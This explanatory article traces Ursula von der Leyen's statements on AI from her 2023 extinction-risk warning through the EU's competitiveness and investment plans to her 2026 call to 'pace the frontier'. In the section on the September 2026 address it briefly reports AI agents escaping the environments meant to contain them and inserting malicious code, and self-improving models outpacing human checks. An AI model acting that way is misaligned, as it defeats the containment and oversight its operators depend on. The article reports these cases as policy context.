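# Ursula von der Leyen on AI: from the 2023 extinction-risk warning to the competitiveness agenda

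## What von der Leyen has said about the dangers of AI, 2023 to 2026

Ursula von der Leyen, a German Christian Democrat, has been President of the European Commission, the EU's executive, since December 2019. In a speech to the European Parliament in September 2023, she quoted a warning that AI could cause human extinction. Over the next two years, she largely stopped discussing danger in her main speeches on AI and focused instead on independence, investment and computing power. In September 2026 she discussed the dangers again, in more concrete terms, and backed calls to slow the development of the most capable models. In the same speech, she told the Parliament that Europe could profit from AI without building those models itself.

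### The office, the law and the warning

The Commission proposes EU laws and enforces some of them, but it needs the European Parliament, which EU citizens elect, and the Council, where national governments sit, to pass them. The President sets the Commission's programme, so she can put a subject on the agenda, have a law drafted or call companies to a meeting, but she cannot by herself stop a company from training a model.

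Her main platform is the State of the Union address, a speech to the Parliament each September that sets out priorities for the year ahead. The EU treaties do not require it. A 2010 agreement between the Parliament and the Commission introduced it, partly so that the Parliament could hold the Commission to account, according to the Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2026). Her announcements there have no legal force, but members can ask about them a year later.

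The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI, bans a few uses and sets duties for high-risk systems, which are those that can seriously affect safety or rights in areas such as hiring, credit or medical devices. It sets separate duties for general-purpose models, with the heaviest for the most capable. In September 2023 the law was still a draft. The Commission had proposed it in April 2021, well before ChatGPT, and the Parliament had settled its position only in June 2023. The Parliament and the Council were still negotiating, among other things, how to treat general-purpose models, which the Commission's first draft had hardly considered.

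The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit, published the one-sentence warning in May 2023. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern machine learning, and the heads of three leading AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The statement gives no probability, mechanism or remedy, so people who disagreed about all of these could still sign it.

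### The address of September 2023

The AI passage of the *2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen* began with the benefits of better healthcare, higher productivity and help against climate change. Von der Leyen then told the Parliament about what she called "very real threats", quoting a warning from hundreds of developers, academics and experts that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. She did not say how AI might cause extinction or how likely she thought it was.

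Speaking for herself, von der Leyen argued that AI had civilian and military uses, was widely accessible, and was advancing faster than even its developers had anticipated, so there was a "narrowing window of opportunity" to guide it responsibly. She concluded that lawmakers should hurry, but she did not ask anyone to build AI more slowly.

She proposed a global framework with three pillars: guardrails, governance and guiding innovation. The guardrails were the AI Act, which she described as "pro-innovation" and as a blueprint for the whole world. She asked the Parliament and the Council to adopt it as soon as possible.

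On governance, she wanted a single supervisory system within the EU and an international panel on AI similar to the IPCC, the UN-backed body that summarises climate science for governments. The panel would include scientists, technology companies and independent experts, and would study AI's benefits as well as its risks.

Under the innovation pillar, von der Leyen announced that the EU would open its public supercomputers to AI start-ups to train their models. She also wanted a dialogue with AI companies. Seven large firms in the United States had already accepted voluntary rules on safety and security, and she said the Commission would ask companies in Europe to commit to the principles of the AI Act before it applied. She intended these steps to lead to minimum global standards.

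The programme's law on hiring software and medical devices and its offer of free supercomputer time do little to reduce the risk of extinction. The proposed scientific panel came closest to addressing the warning, since it would at least have advised governments on how seriously to take it.

The economic part of the speech, just before the extinction warning, was longer than the warning and already contained the competitiveness agenda that would later overshadow it. Von der Leyen promised first proposals within a month towards cutting companies' reporting obligations at European level by 25%. She pointed to the competitiveness check that an independent board carries out on every new piece of legislation. She also announced that she had asked Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, for a report on the future of European competitiveness.

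When von der Leyen quoted the CAIS statement, she also entered a dispute about which AI risks deserve attention. *Nature* had argued in June 2023 that talk of an AI doomsday drew attention away from existing harms, such as biased decisions and disinformation. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, had replied that societies can manage several risks at once. The dispute mattered in Brussels because negotiators still had to decide how much of the AI Act should deal with powerful general models and how much with everyday uses. Although von der Leyen quoted the safety advocates' warning, most of her measures addressed the problems their critics cared about.

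### What became of the 2023 proposals

Most of her proposals came about in some form. The Parliament and the Council agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, including a tier of duties for the most capable general-purpose models, and the law entered into force in August 2024. A later amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed part of it. In 2024 the Commission set up an AI Office to supervise general-purpose models. This at least partly met her call for a single European system, though national authorities kept much of the remaining supervision.

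In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a body similar to the IPCC for AI that von der Leyen had called for. The 40 experts on this Independent International Scientific Panel on AI are to summarise research on the technology's opportunities, risks and effects. It would be a stretch to credit her with the panel, since France and Canada had suggested one on the IPCC model as early as 2018 and a UN advisory body recommended one in 2024. Unlike the IPCC, whose members are governments that approve its summaries line by line, the UN panel consists of experts serving in a personal capacity. Companies as such have no seats, although von der Leyen had wanted them included. A group of experts led by Bengio started earlier and has written the International AI Safety Report since the British government's summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023.

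The early commitments became the AI Pact. By September 2024, more than a hundred companies had signed its pledges, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, though Meta and Apple were not in that first group. The core pledges are modest and do not address the extinction warning von der Leyen had quoted. Signatories promise to draw up a strategy for complying with the AI Act, identify which of their systems are likely to count as high-risk, and teach their staff about AI.

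The EU changed the rules of its joint computing programme in 2024 so that start-ups could use the supercomputers, and sites called AI factories developed around them. There has been less progress on minimum global standards. The G7 countries agreed a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in October 2023, but it is voluntary.

### 2024 and 2025

Von der Leyen returned to the dangers of AI at Bletchley Park, seven weeks after the address. She argued for independent scientists who could test advanced systems, safety standards accepted worldwide, the reporting of serious incidents and an international alert system. These proposals addressed the extinction warning more directly than anything in the September programme.

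Her tone changed in January 2024, when she called herself a tech optimist at the World Economic Forum in Davos and spoke of a global race that would reward those who moved first. She gave no State of the Union address in 2024, an election year. In the political guidelines with which she sought a second term that July, she treated safety as something the AI Act had dealt with and said that Europe must now concentrate on becoming a leader in AI innovation. She took the same position in a speech in Paris in February 2025 and announced funding to support it.

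In May 2025 von der Leyen told a conference on the EU budget that the Commission now expected AI to approach human reasoning in 2026, where it had once expected 2050. She gave the speed of AI as a reason for a more flexible budget, whereas in 2023 it had been her reason for rules.

She opened the *2025 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen* by saying "Europe is in a fight", and presented AI as a means of winning it. She called European AI "crucial for our independence", in the translation used by both heise online's *Resilience 2.0* and the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, an EU website. Both accounts cover European models and Europe's wish to be the home of the next wave of frontier technology, but neither mentions extinction or loss of control.

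As late as June 2026, von der Leyen was concerned about access to AI models. US authorities had just forced Anthropic to block access to its latest models on national security grounds. At the G7 summit in Evian, she told an audience that included Amodei that the United States and the EU had to be "strong partners" in AI, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *EU chief says Europe, US need to be 'strong partners in AI'* (2026). She added that it was in both sides' interest for their citizens and companies to be able to use the best models safely.

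### The address of September 2026

Three months later she called for those models to improve more slowly. She used the phrase "pace the frontier", which Amodei had coined four days earlier in an essay of 12 September (Stanciuc, 2026, *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown*). In it, he urged competing laboratories to improve their models' capabilities more slowly, to let third parties carry out evaluations from inside the companies, and to seek an antitrust exemption in Washington so that they could coordinate without breaking competition law. Altman and Elon Musk backed the idea the same day.

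On 16 September, von der Leyen named AI and climate change as the two issues that would decide Europe's future prosperity and security, according to *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers* (Zorz, 2026), the fullest English account of the passage. She was still optimistic about AI, provided governments dealt with the risks. Without this, she said, "we will never be able to unlock AI's possibilities", as quoted in *State of the Union 2026* (European Commission, 2026), a sheet of quotations and initiatives. She could fit safety into a speech about competitiveness because she presented it as a condition of the economic gain.

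The first danger was hacking, "on a level we never thought possible", with tools that adversaries would soon have as well. The second was self-improving models, which help to build more capable versions of themselves. If each version speeds up work on the next, progress can become too fast for the people who are supposed to check it. As evidence, she pointed to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, which had escaped the environments meant to contain them or had inserted malicious code. B.T.'s *EU vil sætte tempoet ned og skabe sikker og mere klimavenlig AI* (2026), a Danish wire report, says she called these cases merely the tip of the iceberg. She also mentioned the alarm among developers since the breach of Hugging Face, a site where they share models. The breach came to light in July, and press reports connected it with testing at OpenAI.

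Von der Leyen then told the Parliament that the chief executives of AI companies say it is "time to slow down on the self-recursive models". She added, "If the people developing the technology are clear, then we should be too."

The companies were less clear than that. The day before, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had publicly taken the opposite side. He argued that every lab already has the responsibility and the incentive to move at a pace that lets it train models safely, and that liability for harm adds to the incentive. The News International's *EU steps up AI safety push with frontier labs talks* (2026) notes that Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had also pushed back. Von der Leyen did limit her claim to "the most advanced companies", which may leave out Meta and probably leaves out Nvidia. Even so, she described agreement to the members of Parliament while the industry was in dispute.

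She announced that she would invite the main frontier labs to discuss "how we can support ongoing industry efforts to pace the frontier", and that the EU would work with Canada, the United Kingdom and others on evaluating and verifying models, on early warning and on AI security. With Mark Carney, the Canadian Prime Minister, in the chamber as her guest, she proposed widening the EU's trade agreement with Canada into an alliance that would also cover AI. She argued that the AI Act gave Europe the standing to lead such work.

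Much of the rest of the passage was about using AI. She told the Parliament that Europeans "do not need to be the ones who develop the frontier technology" to draw the greatest value from it. Her example was the printing press, which a German invented and all of Western Europe mastered. She promised initiatives in November for health, transport, agri-food, advanced manufacturing, and defence and space. She said Europe also needed its own AI capabilities, above all for national security, and more computing power, though she gave no figures.

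Soares and Jahangir (2026), in *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means*, call her remark about frontier technology a major shift from 2025, when she described European AI as essential to the continent's independence. Her ambition has changed, but the two positions are consistent if independence means control over computing power and applications. The events of June are a harder problem for her, because if Washington can have an American company switch off its best models, a Europe that relies on foreign frontier technology can use it only as long as foreign governments allow.

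### The two warnings compared

Von der Leyen's 2026 wording is narrower and more concrete than her 2023 warning. In 2023 she passed on a warning about extinction without describing how AI might cause it. In 2026, according to published accounts, she warned of hacking, escaped agents and models that improve themselves, dangers that an official could in principle test for. Those accounts do not contain the word "extinction".

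Von der Leyen also had better evidence by 2026, when she could cite incidents rather than just a list of signatures, as in 2023. But to argue that the danger called for slowing down, she again relied on authority, this time that of a smaller group. The 2023 signatories included academics with nothing to sell, while the chief executives she relied on in 2026 run the companies whose pace is in question. Some of them stand to gain from an agreed slowdown, because whoever is ahead when everyone slows down is likely to stay ahead. They may still be right about the danger, but their interest in the outcome is a reason for a regulator to want evidence from other sources too.

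Von der Leyen's milder call, for responsible guidance, was backed by stronger action, a law that the Parliament was about to finish, while her call to slow down came with an invitation. Stanciuc points out that the Commission already holds enforcement powers over the same models, but nothing in the accounts of the speech suggests that she threatened to use them. She offered to support what the industry was doing, much as in 2023 she had asked companies to follow the AI Act's principles before they had to. The partnerships on evaluation and early warning are more substantial and build on what she had proposed at Bletchley Park.

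The text around the passage had changed less than the passage itself. In the opening part of the speech, which the Sofia Globe printed as *VDL's 2026 State of the EU address to the European Parliament* (2026), she called kickstarting Europe's economy "our number one priority". The 25% cut of 2023 had by then grown into a programme of twelve packages of simplified rules, which she claimed were saving businesses around €17 billion a year.

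### Reactions and the promised meeting

Risto Uuk, who heads European policy at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, told Soares and Jahangir that von der Leyen had been "unusually direct" about advanced models. He still wanted clear red lines, independent evaluation of the most powerful systems, and an explanation of what Europe would do if nobody could show that a system remained under meaningful human control. This relates to the weakest point of the speech, which is that a lab could come to the meeting and then decline to slow down without having given up anything.

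Cori Crider, executive director of the Future of Tech Institute, disliked "hearing Amodei's 'pace the frontier' rhetoric being copied almost wholesale". She also complained that Europe knows it needs its own infrastructure but behaves as if it could advance only through Big Tech. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, which tracks lobbying in Brussels, found it ironic that von der Leyen praised guardrails while the Commission was loosening digital rules with the industry's help.

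Nicole Lemke, a researcher at the think tank interface, read the invitation as a sign that Europe wants a role in governing frontier risks. But she doubted that Europe can leave building frontier models to others. She argued that frontier expertise compounds and includes the ability to evaluate AI systems. In her view, Europe need not win the race to scale up models, but without enough technical depth it would lose its advantage in applying them. If she is right, the two halves of the speech conflict, because the evaluation work that von der Leyen promised with Canada and Britain requires people with inside knowledge of frontier models.

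Business was happier, and Dansk Industri, the Danish employers' federation, welcomed the attention to innovation as well as regulation and asked for investment, computing power and access to data. Members of the European Parliament were divided, according to Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026), and sceptics among them noted that most leading developers are based outside Europe.

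Von der Leyen gave no date for the meeting with the labs and did not name the companies she would invite. By early December 2026 there was no public sign of the meeting or of any agreement from it, though talks may have taken place unannounced. EU heads of government held their first summit on AI in Dublin on 13 November. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc's first AI summit*, the two outsiders due to brief them were Hinton and Arthur Mensch, head of the French developer Mistral.

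## The reasons she gave for putting competitiveness first

Between her two warnings, von der Leyen began her case for AI with Europe's slow growth. She argued that European productivity had grown more slowly than American productivity, and that much of the difference came from digital technology. In her view, AI was the next technology likely to spread through the whole economy, and Europe lacked the computing power, capital and simple rules to use it well. Most of the evidence for this argument comes from the report she commissioned from Mario Draghi in 2023. From 2025 she put more weight on another reason, that Europe could lose access to AI if it depended on foreign systems.

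### The Draghi report

In the foreword to *The future of European competitiveness* (2024), Draghi attributed the wide gap in output between the EU and the United States mainly to a sharper slowdown in European productivity. Since 2000, real disposable income per person had grown almost twice as much in the US as in the EU. He argued that, excluding the digital technology sector, European productivity had roughly kept pace with that of the US over two decades. Europe had largely missed the gains from the internet, and he feared it would miss those from AI too. According to heise online's *Draghi competition report*, he thought a weak AI industry would hold back other companies' productivity and threaten Europe's lead in advanced robotics.

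Draghi's figures showed the EU far behind the US in AI. American companies received 61% of global funding for AI start-ups, Chinese companies 17% and EU companies 6%, according to the Italian news agency ANSA (2024). US developers had built 73% of foundation models, the large general models that underlie many applications, since 2017, Italy News reported. Training and running such models takes a lot of electricity, which can cost two to three times as much in Europe as in the US, according to Fortune (2026). Draghi estimated that Europe needed an extra €750 billion to €800 billion of investment a year, though this also covered defence and the climate transition.

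Draghi also blamed regulation. He counted around 100 laws focused on technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks, in a passage Collison reprints in *Draghi on Europe*. One of his examples was the AI Act, which puts extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. He objected that some leading models already exceeded the threshold, but this is a weak objection because lawmakers meant it to catch leading models. He made a better argument about cost, which is that large companies, often from outside Europe, can afford to comply, while young ones may decide not to operate in the EU at all.

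Draghi praised the aims of the AI Act and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, but thought that their complexity and overlaps could harm European AI. He did not ask for the AI Act's repeal. According to IAPP's *A view from Brussels*, he recommended simpler GDPR rules that all member states would apply in the same way, an end to overlaps with the AI Act, and faster use of AI in ten sectors, including cars, energy and agriculture.

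The figures show that Europe was behind, but not that the AI Act was responsible. The law had entered into force only a month before Draghi's report came out, and none of its duties applied yet. The prospect of it may have put off some investors, but it can hardly explain where most foundation models had come from since 2017. The GDPR, which has applied since 2018, is a more plausible cause. So are expensive energy, scarce risk capital and a divided European market, all of which Draghi also blamed. His evidence therefore supports investment more strongly than loosening the AI Act.

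### The guidelines of July 2024

Von der Leyen made many of the same points before Draghi finished his report. In *Europe's Choice* (2024), the guidelines for her second term, she wrote that lower productivity was holding back Europe's competitiveness, and that a central cause was the slow spread of digital technology. She promised supercomputing capacity for AI start-ups within 100 days, a strategy for using AI in industry and public services, and a European AI Research Council that would pool resources, as the particle physics laboratory CERN does. She also wanted to keep more of Europe's savings at home, since €300 billion a year was going to foreign markets.

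Under the guidelines, every commissioner was to reduce administrative burdens, and a vice-president would "stress-test" the whole body of EU law. But von der Leyen also promised tougher enforcement of the EU's laws on large online platforms, most of which are American, and wrote that tech giants had to take responsibility for their "enormous systemic power".

She turned these plans into instructions in September 2024, about a week after the Draghi report. In her mission letter to Henna Virkkunen, the Finnish politician she had chosen to oversee technology, she asked for the AI factories, the strategy for applying AI, and a new law to increase Europe's cloud and AI computing capacity. She asked Ekaterina Zaharieva, the Bulgarian nominee for research and start-ups, to help set up the AI research council. In the letters she also repeated her 2023 target of cutting reporting burdens by 25%, and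 set a 35% target for small and medium-sized companies.

### The Paris speech

Von der Leyen took the argument to the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025, the third in a series of international summits that began at Bletchley Park. In her *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit* (2025), she treated safety as a subject the earlier summits had covered, saying that they had built a consensus that "AI will be safe" and that this one was about action. Governments can agree that AI will be safe without knowing how to make it safe. In the same opening paragraph, she mentioned that some people expected models to approach human reasoning within a year. She took this as a reason for Europe to speed up and proposed no new safety measure.

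She told those who thought Europe had already lost that the AI race was "far from over", because the frontier kept moving and few companies had yet adopted the technology. She wanted Europe to focus on adoption, especially in industry, where it had manufacturing data and know-how that others lacked. She also wanted Europe's researchers and companies to share computing power and data, and she favoured open source because openly released systems can spread faster.

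She did not give up on frontier AI, however. She announced a plan to mobilise €200 billion and AI gigafactories to train "very large models". She was already naming adoption as Europe's focus in early 2025, so her September 2026 remark that Europeans need not develop frontier technology looks more like a change of emphasis than the major shift Soares and Jahangir saw.

Von der Leyen still insisted that AI had to be safe. She defended the AI Act as a single set of safety rules for 450 million people, in place of 27 national ones, and argued that safety was in the interest of business. She then promised to cut red tape, but did not say which requirements could be dropped without making AI less safe. She also did not address the fact that developers cannot take back an open model after release if it turns out to be dangerous.

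### American pressure

On the same day in Paris, US Vice President JD Vance warned that too much regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. He urged Europeans to look at AI "with optimism rather than trepidation". French President Emmanuel Macron promised simplification and wanted Europe to "resynchronize with the rest of the world". Virkkunen said the Commission would apply the AI Act in an innovation-friendly way. Bortoletto (2025) wrote in *Von der Leyen's "European way" to artificial intelligence* that Brussels appeared to be aligning itself with Washington.

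The dates suggest that Washington did not start the shift. Von der Leyen first telephoned Draghi in 2023, as she recalled in *Opening keynote speech by President von der Leyen* (2025), given at a conference on his report. Her guidelines and the report both came out before Donald Trump won the November 2024 presidential election. The Commission published the Competitiveness Compass, its plan for acting on the report, two weeks before Vance spoke. In it, the Commission warned that Europe risked lower incomes and less welfare without higher productivity, according to its *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2025)30* (2025).

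American pressure may have mattered more later. In the summer of 2025, Trump threatened tariffs and export controls against countries that regulated American technology companies, even though a new trade deal had apparently left the EU's digital laws alone. AlgorithmWatch's *NGO Letter to von der Leyen on defending digital sovereignty* (2025) urged her to stand firm, but two weeks later Draghi called for deeper reform of the GDPR and a pause on the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems (Markeviciute, 2025). Because Washington and Draghi were pushing in the same direction, it is hard to tell how much each contributed to what the Commission did next. American pressure is a plausible explanation for the timing of changes to the AI Act, but not for the turn to competitiveness. That explanation also fits poorly with von der Leyen's plans for European chips, cloud services and AI, which would make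 Europe less dependent on American suppliers.

### The forecast about human reasoning

In Paris, von der Leyen had attributed the forecast about human reasoning to "some". On 20 May, in her *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference* (2025), she presented it as the Commission's own: "Now we expect this to happen already next year." She objected that the EU fixed 90% of its budget at the start of a seven-year cycle, which left little room to respond to unforeseeable changes.

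The remark was in line with the Commission's AI Continent plan, published the month before. *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (Shrishak and Birhane, 2025) points out that in the plan, the Commission expected the next frontier models to bring a leap "towards Artificial General Intelligence".

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, filed a freedom of information request for the source of the forecast. The Commission eventually cited statements by Amodei, Altman and Nvidia's Huang, according to Combs (2025), in *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence*.

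On 10 November 2025, the ICCL published an open letter to von der Leyen with 73 signatories, according to MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025). A week later, Shrishak and Birhane, two of the critics, put the number at more than 200. The signatories came from fields including computer science, cognitive science, psychology and ethics. They dismissed the executives' statements as marketing and argued that no empirical data supported predictions of imminent human-level reasoning. According to CADE's *Scientists urge European Commission to retract "unscientific" AI claims*, they asked von der Leyen to retract her statement, have companies' claims checked in future and get independent scientific advice.

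According to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*, a Commission spokesperson replied that it was not predicting human-level AI the next year, only saying that progress was faster than older forecasts had suggested and that planning therefore had to stay flexible. This did not fully answer the complaint. Von der Leyen had spoken of AI approaching human reasoning, which is a weaker claim than human-level AI, but she had still made a dated prediction. Some of the coverage, by contrast, exaggerated her claim. MLex reported her as saying that AI would reach human-level reasoning, and Combs described her remark as one about superintelligence, a word she had not used.

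The forecast proved largely accurate. In 2026 an OpenAI system disproved the unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old claim by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points can lie the same distance apart. Futurism reported that OpenAI called this the first time AI had autonomously solved a prominent open problem central to a field of mathematics. Anthropic and its partners said the company's Mythos model could search large amounts of code and combine previously unknown security flaws without human help. By late 2026, AI had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics and could often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

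Von der Leyen had said only that AI would approach human reasoning. By that standard she was right and the scientists were too dismissive, even though AI systems still failed at some things that people find easy. The scientists' complaint about her sources still stands, because she had relied on three executives who gain when governments believe that AI is advancing quickly. She also concluded from the forecast only that the EU should make its budget more flexible, when the same forecast gave it as much reason to check whether its safety rules were ready.

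### Independence and access

In her State of the Union address of September 2025, von der Leyen justified her call for technological independence by describing a world in which "dependencies are ruthlessly weaponised". She was especially concerned that promising start-ups in AI and other key technologies were turning to foreign investors because they could not find enough risk capital in Europe. As a result, she said, wealth and jobs went abroad and Europe lost control of its technology.

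Independence and productivity sometimes require different policies. A company that only wants to become more productive should use the best AI it can get, even if that AI is American. Independence may mean paying for a European alternative that is worse or more expensive. Von der Leyen usually presented the two goals together and did not say how much productivity she would give up for independence.

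At the conference on the Draghi report six days later, von der Leyen said that the number of European businesses adopting AI had risen by 67% in a year, which she contrasted with the slow move online thirty years earlier. The starting point was low, since an EU document from around the time of the conference put the share of businesses using AI at only 13.5%. By June 2026 she was describing Europe and the United States as level on adoption, though she maintained that industry in particular still had much more to do. If the two were level, European rules cannot have been a large obstacle to using AI, though they may have hindered the companies developing it.

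She returned to the danger of AI in her speeches that same month. On 15 June, in her *Statement by President von der Leyen with President Costa at the G7* (2026), she said that frontier models would drive progress in science but also "multiply the risks". She wanted independent bodies to test new models before release, as happens with aircraft and medical devices, and she wanted G7 countries to share what they learned. She then called on the G7 to win "the battle of adoption".

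Two days later, at a lunch with G7 leaders and technology executives, von der Leyen made her appeal for a partnership with Washington. The American order to Anthropic had applied only to foreign nationals, but the company had disabled the models for all users. Yet von der Leyen praised American efforts to make AI companies release powerful models responsibly, according to Payne and Brice of Reuters. She may have meant the voluntary checks on new models that Washington had put under its Commerce Secretary. She also mentioned those checks, according to the Greek outlet To Manifesto.

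The shutdown also affected Europe's security. The Malaysian newspaper The Sun Daily (2026) reported that the EU had been negotiating access to Mythos for its cybersecurity agency before the shutdown. Without the model, the agency would find it harder to prepare for attacks that used similar tools. According to Euronews (2026), the Commission took the shutdown as further evidence that Europe needed to strengthen its technological sovereignty.

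On 27 August 2026, von der Leyen told French employers that AI was "an economic and technological battle". She summed up her strategy as "produce and deploy", and said Europe had to control state-of-the-art models as well as computing power, chips, cloud services, data and energy. She did not mention safety in the AI passage of her *Speech by President von der Leyen at the annual conference* (2026). The National reported that French Foreign Minister Jean-Noël Barrot warned the same gathering of a "kill switch", meaning that whoever controls the leading models could cut Europe off to coerce or punish it.

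Less than three weeks later, she told the Parliament that Europeans could leave frontier technology to others. The two speeches are compatible if Europe needs only a few advanced models of its own, for defence and other sensitive uses, and can safely buy the rest. But in August she had said that Europe must not depend on other powers for the technology that runs its factories, infrastructure and services, which covers far more than defence.

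## The investment plans and what they have delivered

Von der Leyen's main answer to Europe's shortage of computing power was InvestAI, a plan she launched in Paris in February 2025 to raise €200 billion for AI. Most of that sum was to come from private investors, who had only declared an intention to spend it. By early December 2026, the EU had selected 19 AI factories around its public supercomputers, but none of the much larger gigafactories at the centre of the plan. By then von der Leyen said Europe needed €500 billion.

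### Where the €200 billion was to come from

Von der Leyen's €200 billion combined two sums. The larger, €150 billion, came from the EU AI Champions Initiative, a group of companies and investors that the American investment firm General Catalyst had brought together. The investors had earmarked the money for AI in Europe over five years but had made no binding commitment to the EU, and they would probably have invested some of it anyway. Some of it may also have appeared in other announcements, since Macron had presented a €109 billion plan for France two days earlier (Kroet, 2025, *EU to mobilise €200 billion for AI investment*).

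The other €50 billion was to come through InvestAI, including €20 billion for a gigafactory fund. According to the European Commission's *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025), the fund would offer investors shares with different levels of risk and return, and the EU budget would carry some of the risk to attract other money. The announcement did not break down the remaining €30 billion.

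The Commission planned to take the EU's first contribution from its existing programmes for digital technology, research and investment (Digital Europe, Horizon Europe and InvestEU). It invited member states to add regional funds they already had. It also cited €10 billion of EU and national support for AI factories, which predated InvestAI. The complaint that the Commission was relabelling old money is therefore fair for the EU's share at launch.

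The Commission answered that public money would attract much more private money. It predicted that the €10 billion for AI factories would bring in over ten times as much private investment. It expects a lower ratio for the gigafactories, about two private euros for every public one.

### What a gigafactory is

In February 2025 the Commission planned four gigafactories with around 100,000 of the latest AI chips each, about four times as many as in the AI factories it was then setting up. It now plans four medium sites with at least 75,000 chips each and three large ones with at least 100,000 each, according to *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026), a note from the digital policy think tank Open Future. That makes at least 600,000 chips in all.

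The operators can start smaller. According to non-binding slides on the Polish government's website, gov.pl, the first phase is 25,000 chips for a medium site and 40,000 for a large one. Operators would have up to 18 months to set it up and up to 12 more to expand. These chip counts are in equivalents of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, so an operator with newer chips would need fewer.

The Commission estimated that each site would cost at least €4 billion to €5 billion, according to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026). The companies and investors behind a site must raise the money to build it, while the EU and the member states promise to buy computing time once it is running. The EU's purchases are capped at 17% of the cost of the computing equipment, and the participating countries must at least match them. A consortium can show lenders this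 guaranteed income, and taxpayers should not have to pay for a site that never opens.

The Commission expects all seven sites together to receive about €10 billion of public money and €20 billion of private money. The EU's half of the public money is €5 billion, but it has firmly committed only €1 billion. The other €4 billion depends on the EU budget for 2028 to 2034, which governments have not yet agreed.

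Researchers, public bodies and companies in the participating countries could use the gigafactories to train, adapt and run models, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). EuroHPC JU is the body through which the EU and participating countries buy supercomputers. Its AI factories give start-ups and small companies free support, but a gigafactory would be a business that sells most of its capacity, and its customers could be anywhere in the world.

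### From four planned sites to seven

In April 2025 the Commission was planning up to five gigafactories and asked companies and governments whether they wanted to build them. It received 76 expressions of interest, for 60 sites in 16 countries. Von der Leyen told the Parliament that September that the private sector's response had been "overwhelming", though the expressions of interest did not commit anyone to build. The Commission later raised the number of sites to seven, which eWeek's *EU Launches €10B Public Funding Push for Seven AI Gigafactories* attributes to strong interest from governments and industry.

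The EU also had to change the law so that EuroHPC JU could support gigafactories. The Commission proposed the amendment in July 2025, and the Council adopted it as Regulation 2026/150 in early 2026. The amended law also sets rules for funding and procurement and protects start-ups' interests, according to EUbusiness. Digital Watch reported in *EU partners with EIB to support AI gigafactories* that the Commission had also signed an agreement with the European Investment Bank, the EU's public lender, that would help consortia turn their proposals into projects that banks could finance.

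EuroHPC JU had planned to invite bids in February 2026 or later, and did so on 30 July. The July opening made it harder for several countries to pay their share from the EU's pandemic recovery fund, which required them to sign contracts by June and pay out the money by August. The German AI industry association KI Bundesverband (2026) had told the Commission in March that this window was too narrow for projects this complex. The Council of the EU had tried to clarify how countries could still meet the August deadline, but the June deadline had passed by the time the call opened.

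Eighteen member states joined the procurement, and bids were due on 12 November. In October the Commission moved the deadline to 3 December after receiving no offers, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). The absence of offers three weeks before the original deadline is weak evidence of a lack of interest, because bidders for large contracts often wait until the last days.

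The next postponement came on 5 November, when EuroHPC JU gave bidders for the medium sites until 4 February 2027 but kept the December date for the large sites. The extension gave member states time to finish their national budget procedures and submit financial commitments, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). Sedlák reported in *Sliby vs. realita* that bureaucracy was also slowing the Czech bid.

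Stanciuc attributed the wider delay to member states' dispute over how much of the 2028–2034 EU budget should go to competitiveness. Until they settle it, consortia have to decide whether to raise billions of euros while four-fifths of the EU's planned purchases have no approved budget. EuroHPC JU still plans to select the winners in early 2027 and expects them to start operating within 18 months. On that schedule, some sites might not open until the second half of 2028, more than three years after the Paris speech.

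### The AI Continent and Apply AI plans

The gigafactories were one part of the AI Continent Action Plan, which the Commission published in April 2025. The other parts covered data, the use of AI in industry, skills, and help for companies to comply with the AI Act. The Commission aimed to have at least 13 AI factories operating by 2026 and to at least triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years.

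The Commission has made the most progress with the AI factories. It announced the first seven in December 2024, within the 100 days von der Leyen had promised. EuroHPC JU now oversees 19, though it is still setting some up. Thirteen smaller sites, called antennas, connect further countries to the network. The Commission also opened a help desk for questions about the AI Act in October 2025 and published a data strategy the following month.

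In 2026, the Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act to expand data centre capacity. The Parliament and the Council still have to agree on it. In its impact assessment, which Open Future cites, the Commission found that data centre operators often lease new capacity to Amazon, Microsoft and Google because those contracts bring a faster return. If that continues, the act could mostly add capacity for American cloud providers.

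The Apply AI Strategy of October 2025 set out measures to promote the use of AI in ten industries, including health, energy, farming and defence, and in the public sector. The Commission wanted organisations to consider AI first when solving a problem. The strategy had a budget of about €1 billion, again from existing programmes. Under a Frontier AI Initiative, the Commission would also bring European developers together to build advanced models. On the same day, it published a separate strategy for science that included RAISE, a pilot version of the AI research council von der Leyen had promised.

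In November 2026, von der Leyen said 37% of European businesses were using AI, according to B.T.'s *Von der Leyen* (2026), up from the 13.5% cited a year earlier. Most of that increase probably had little to do with the €1 billion strategy, because AI was becoming cheaper and more capable everywhere.

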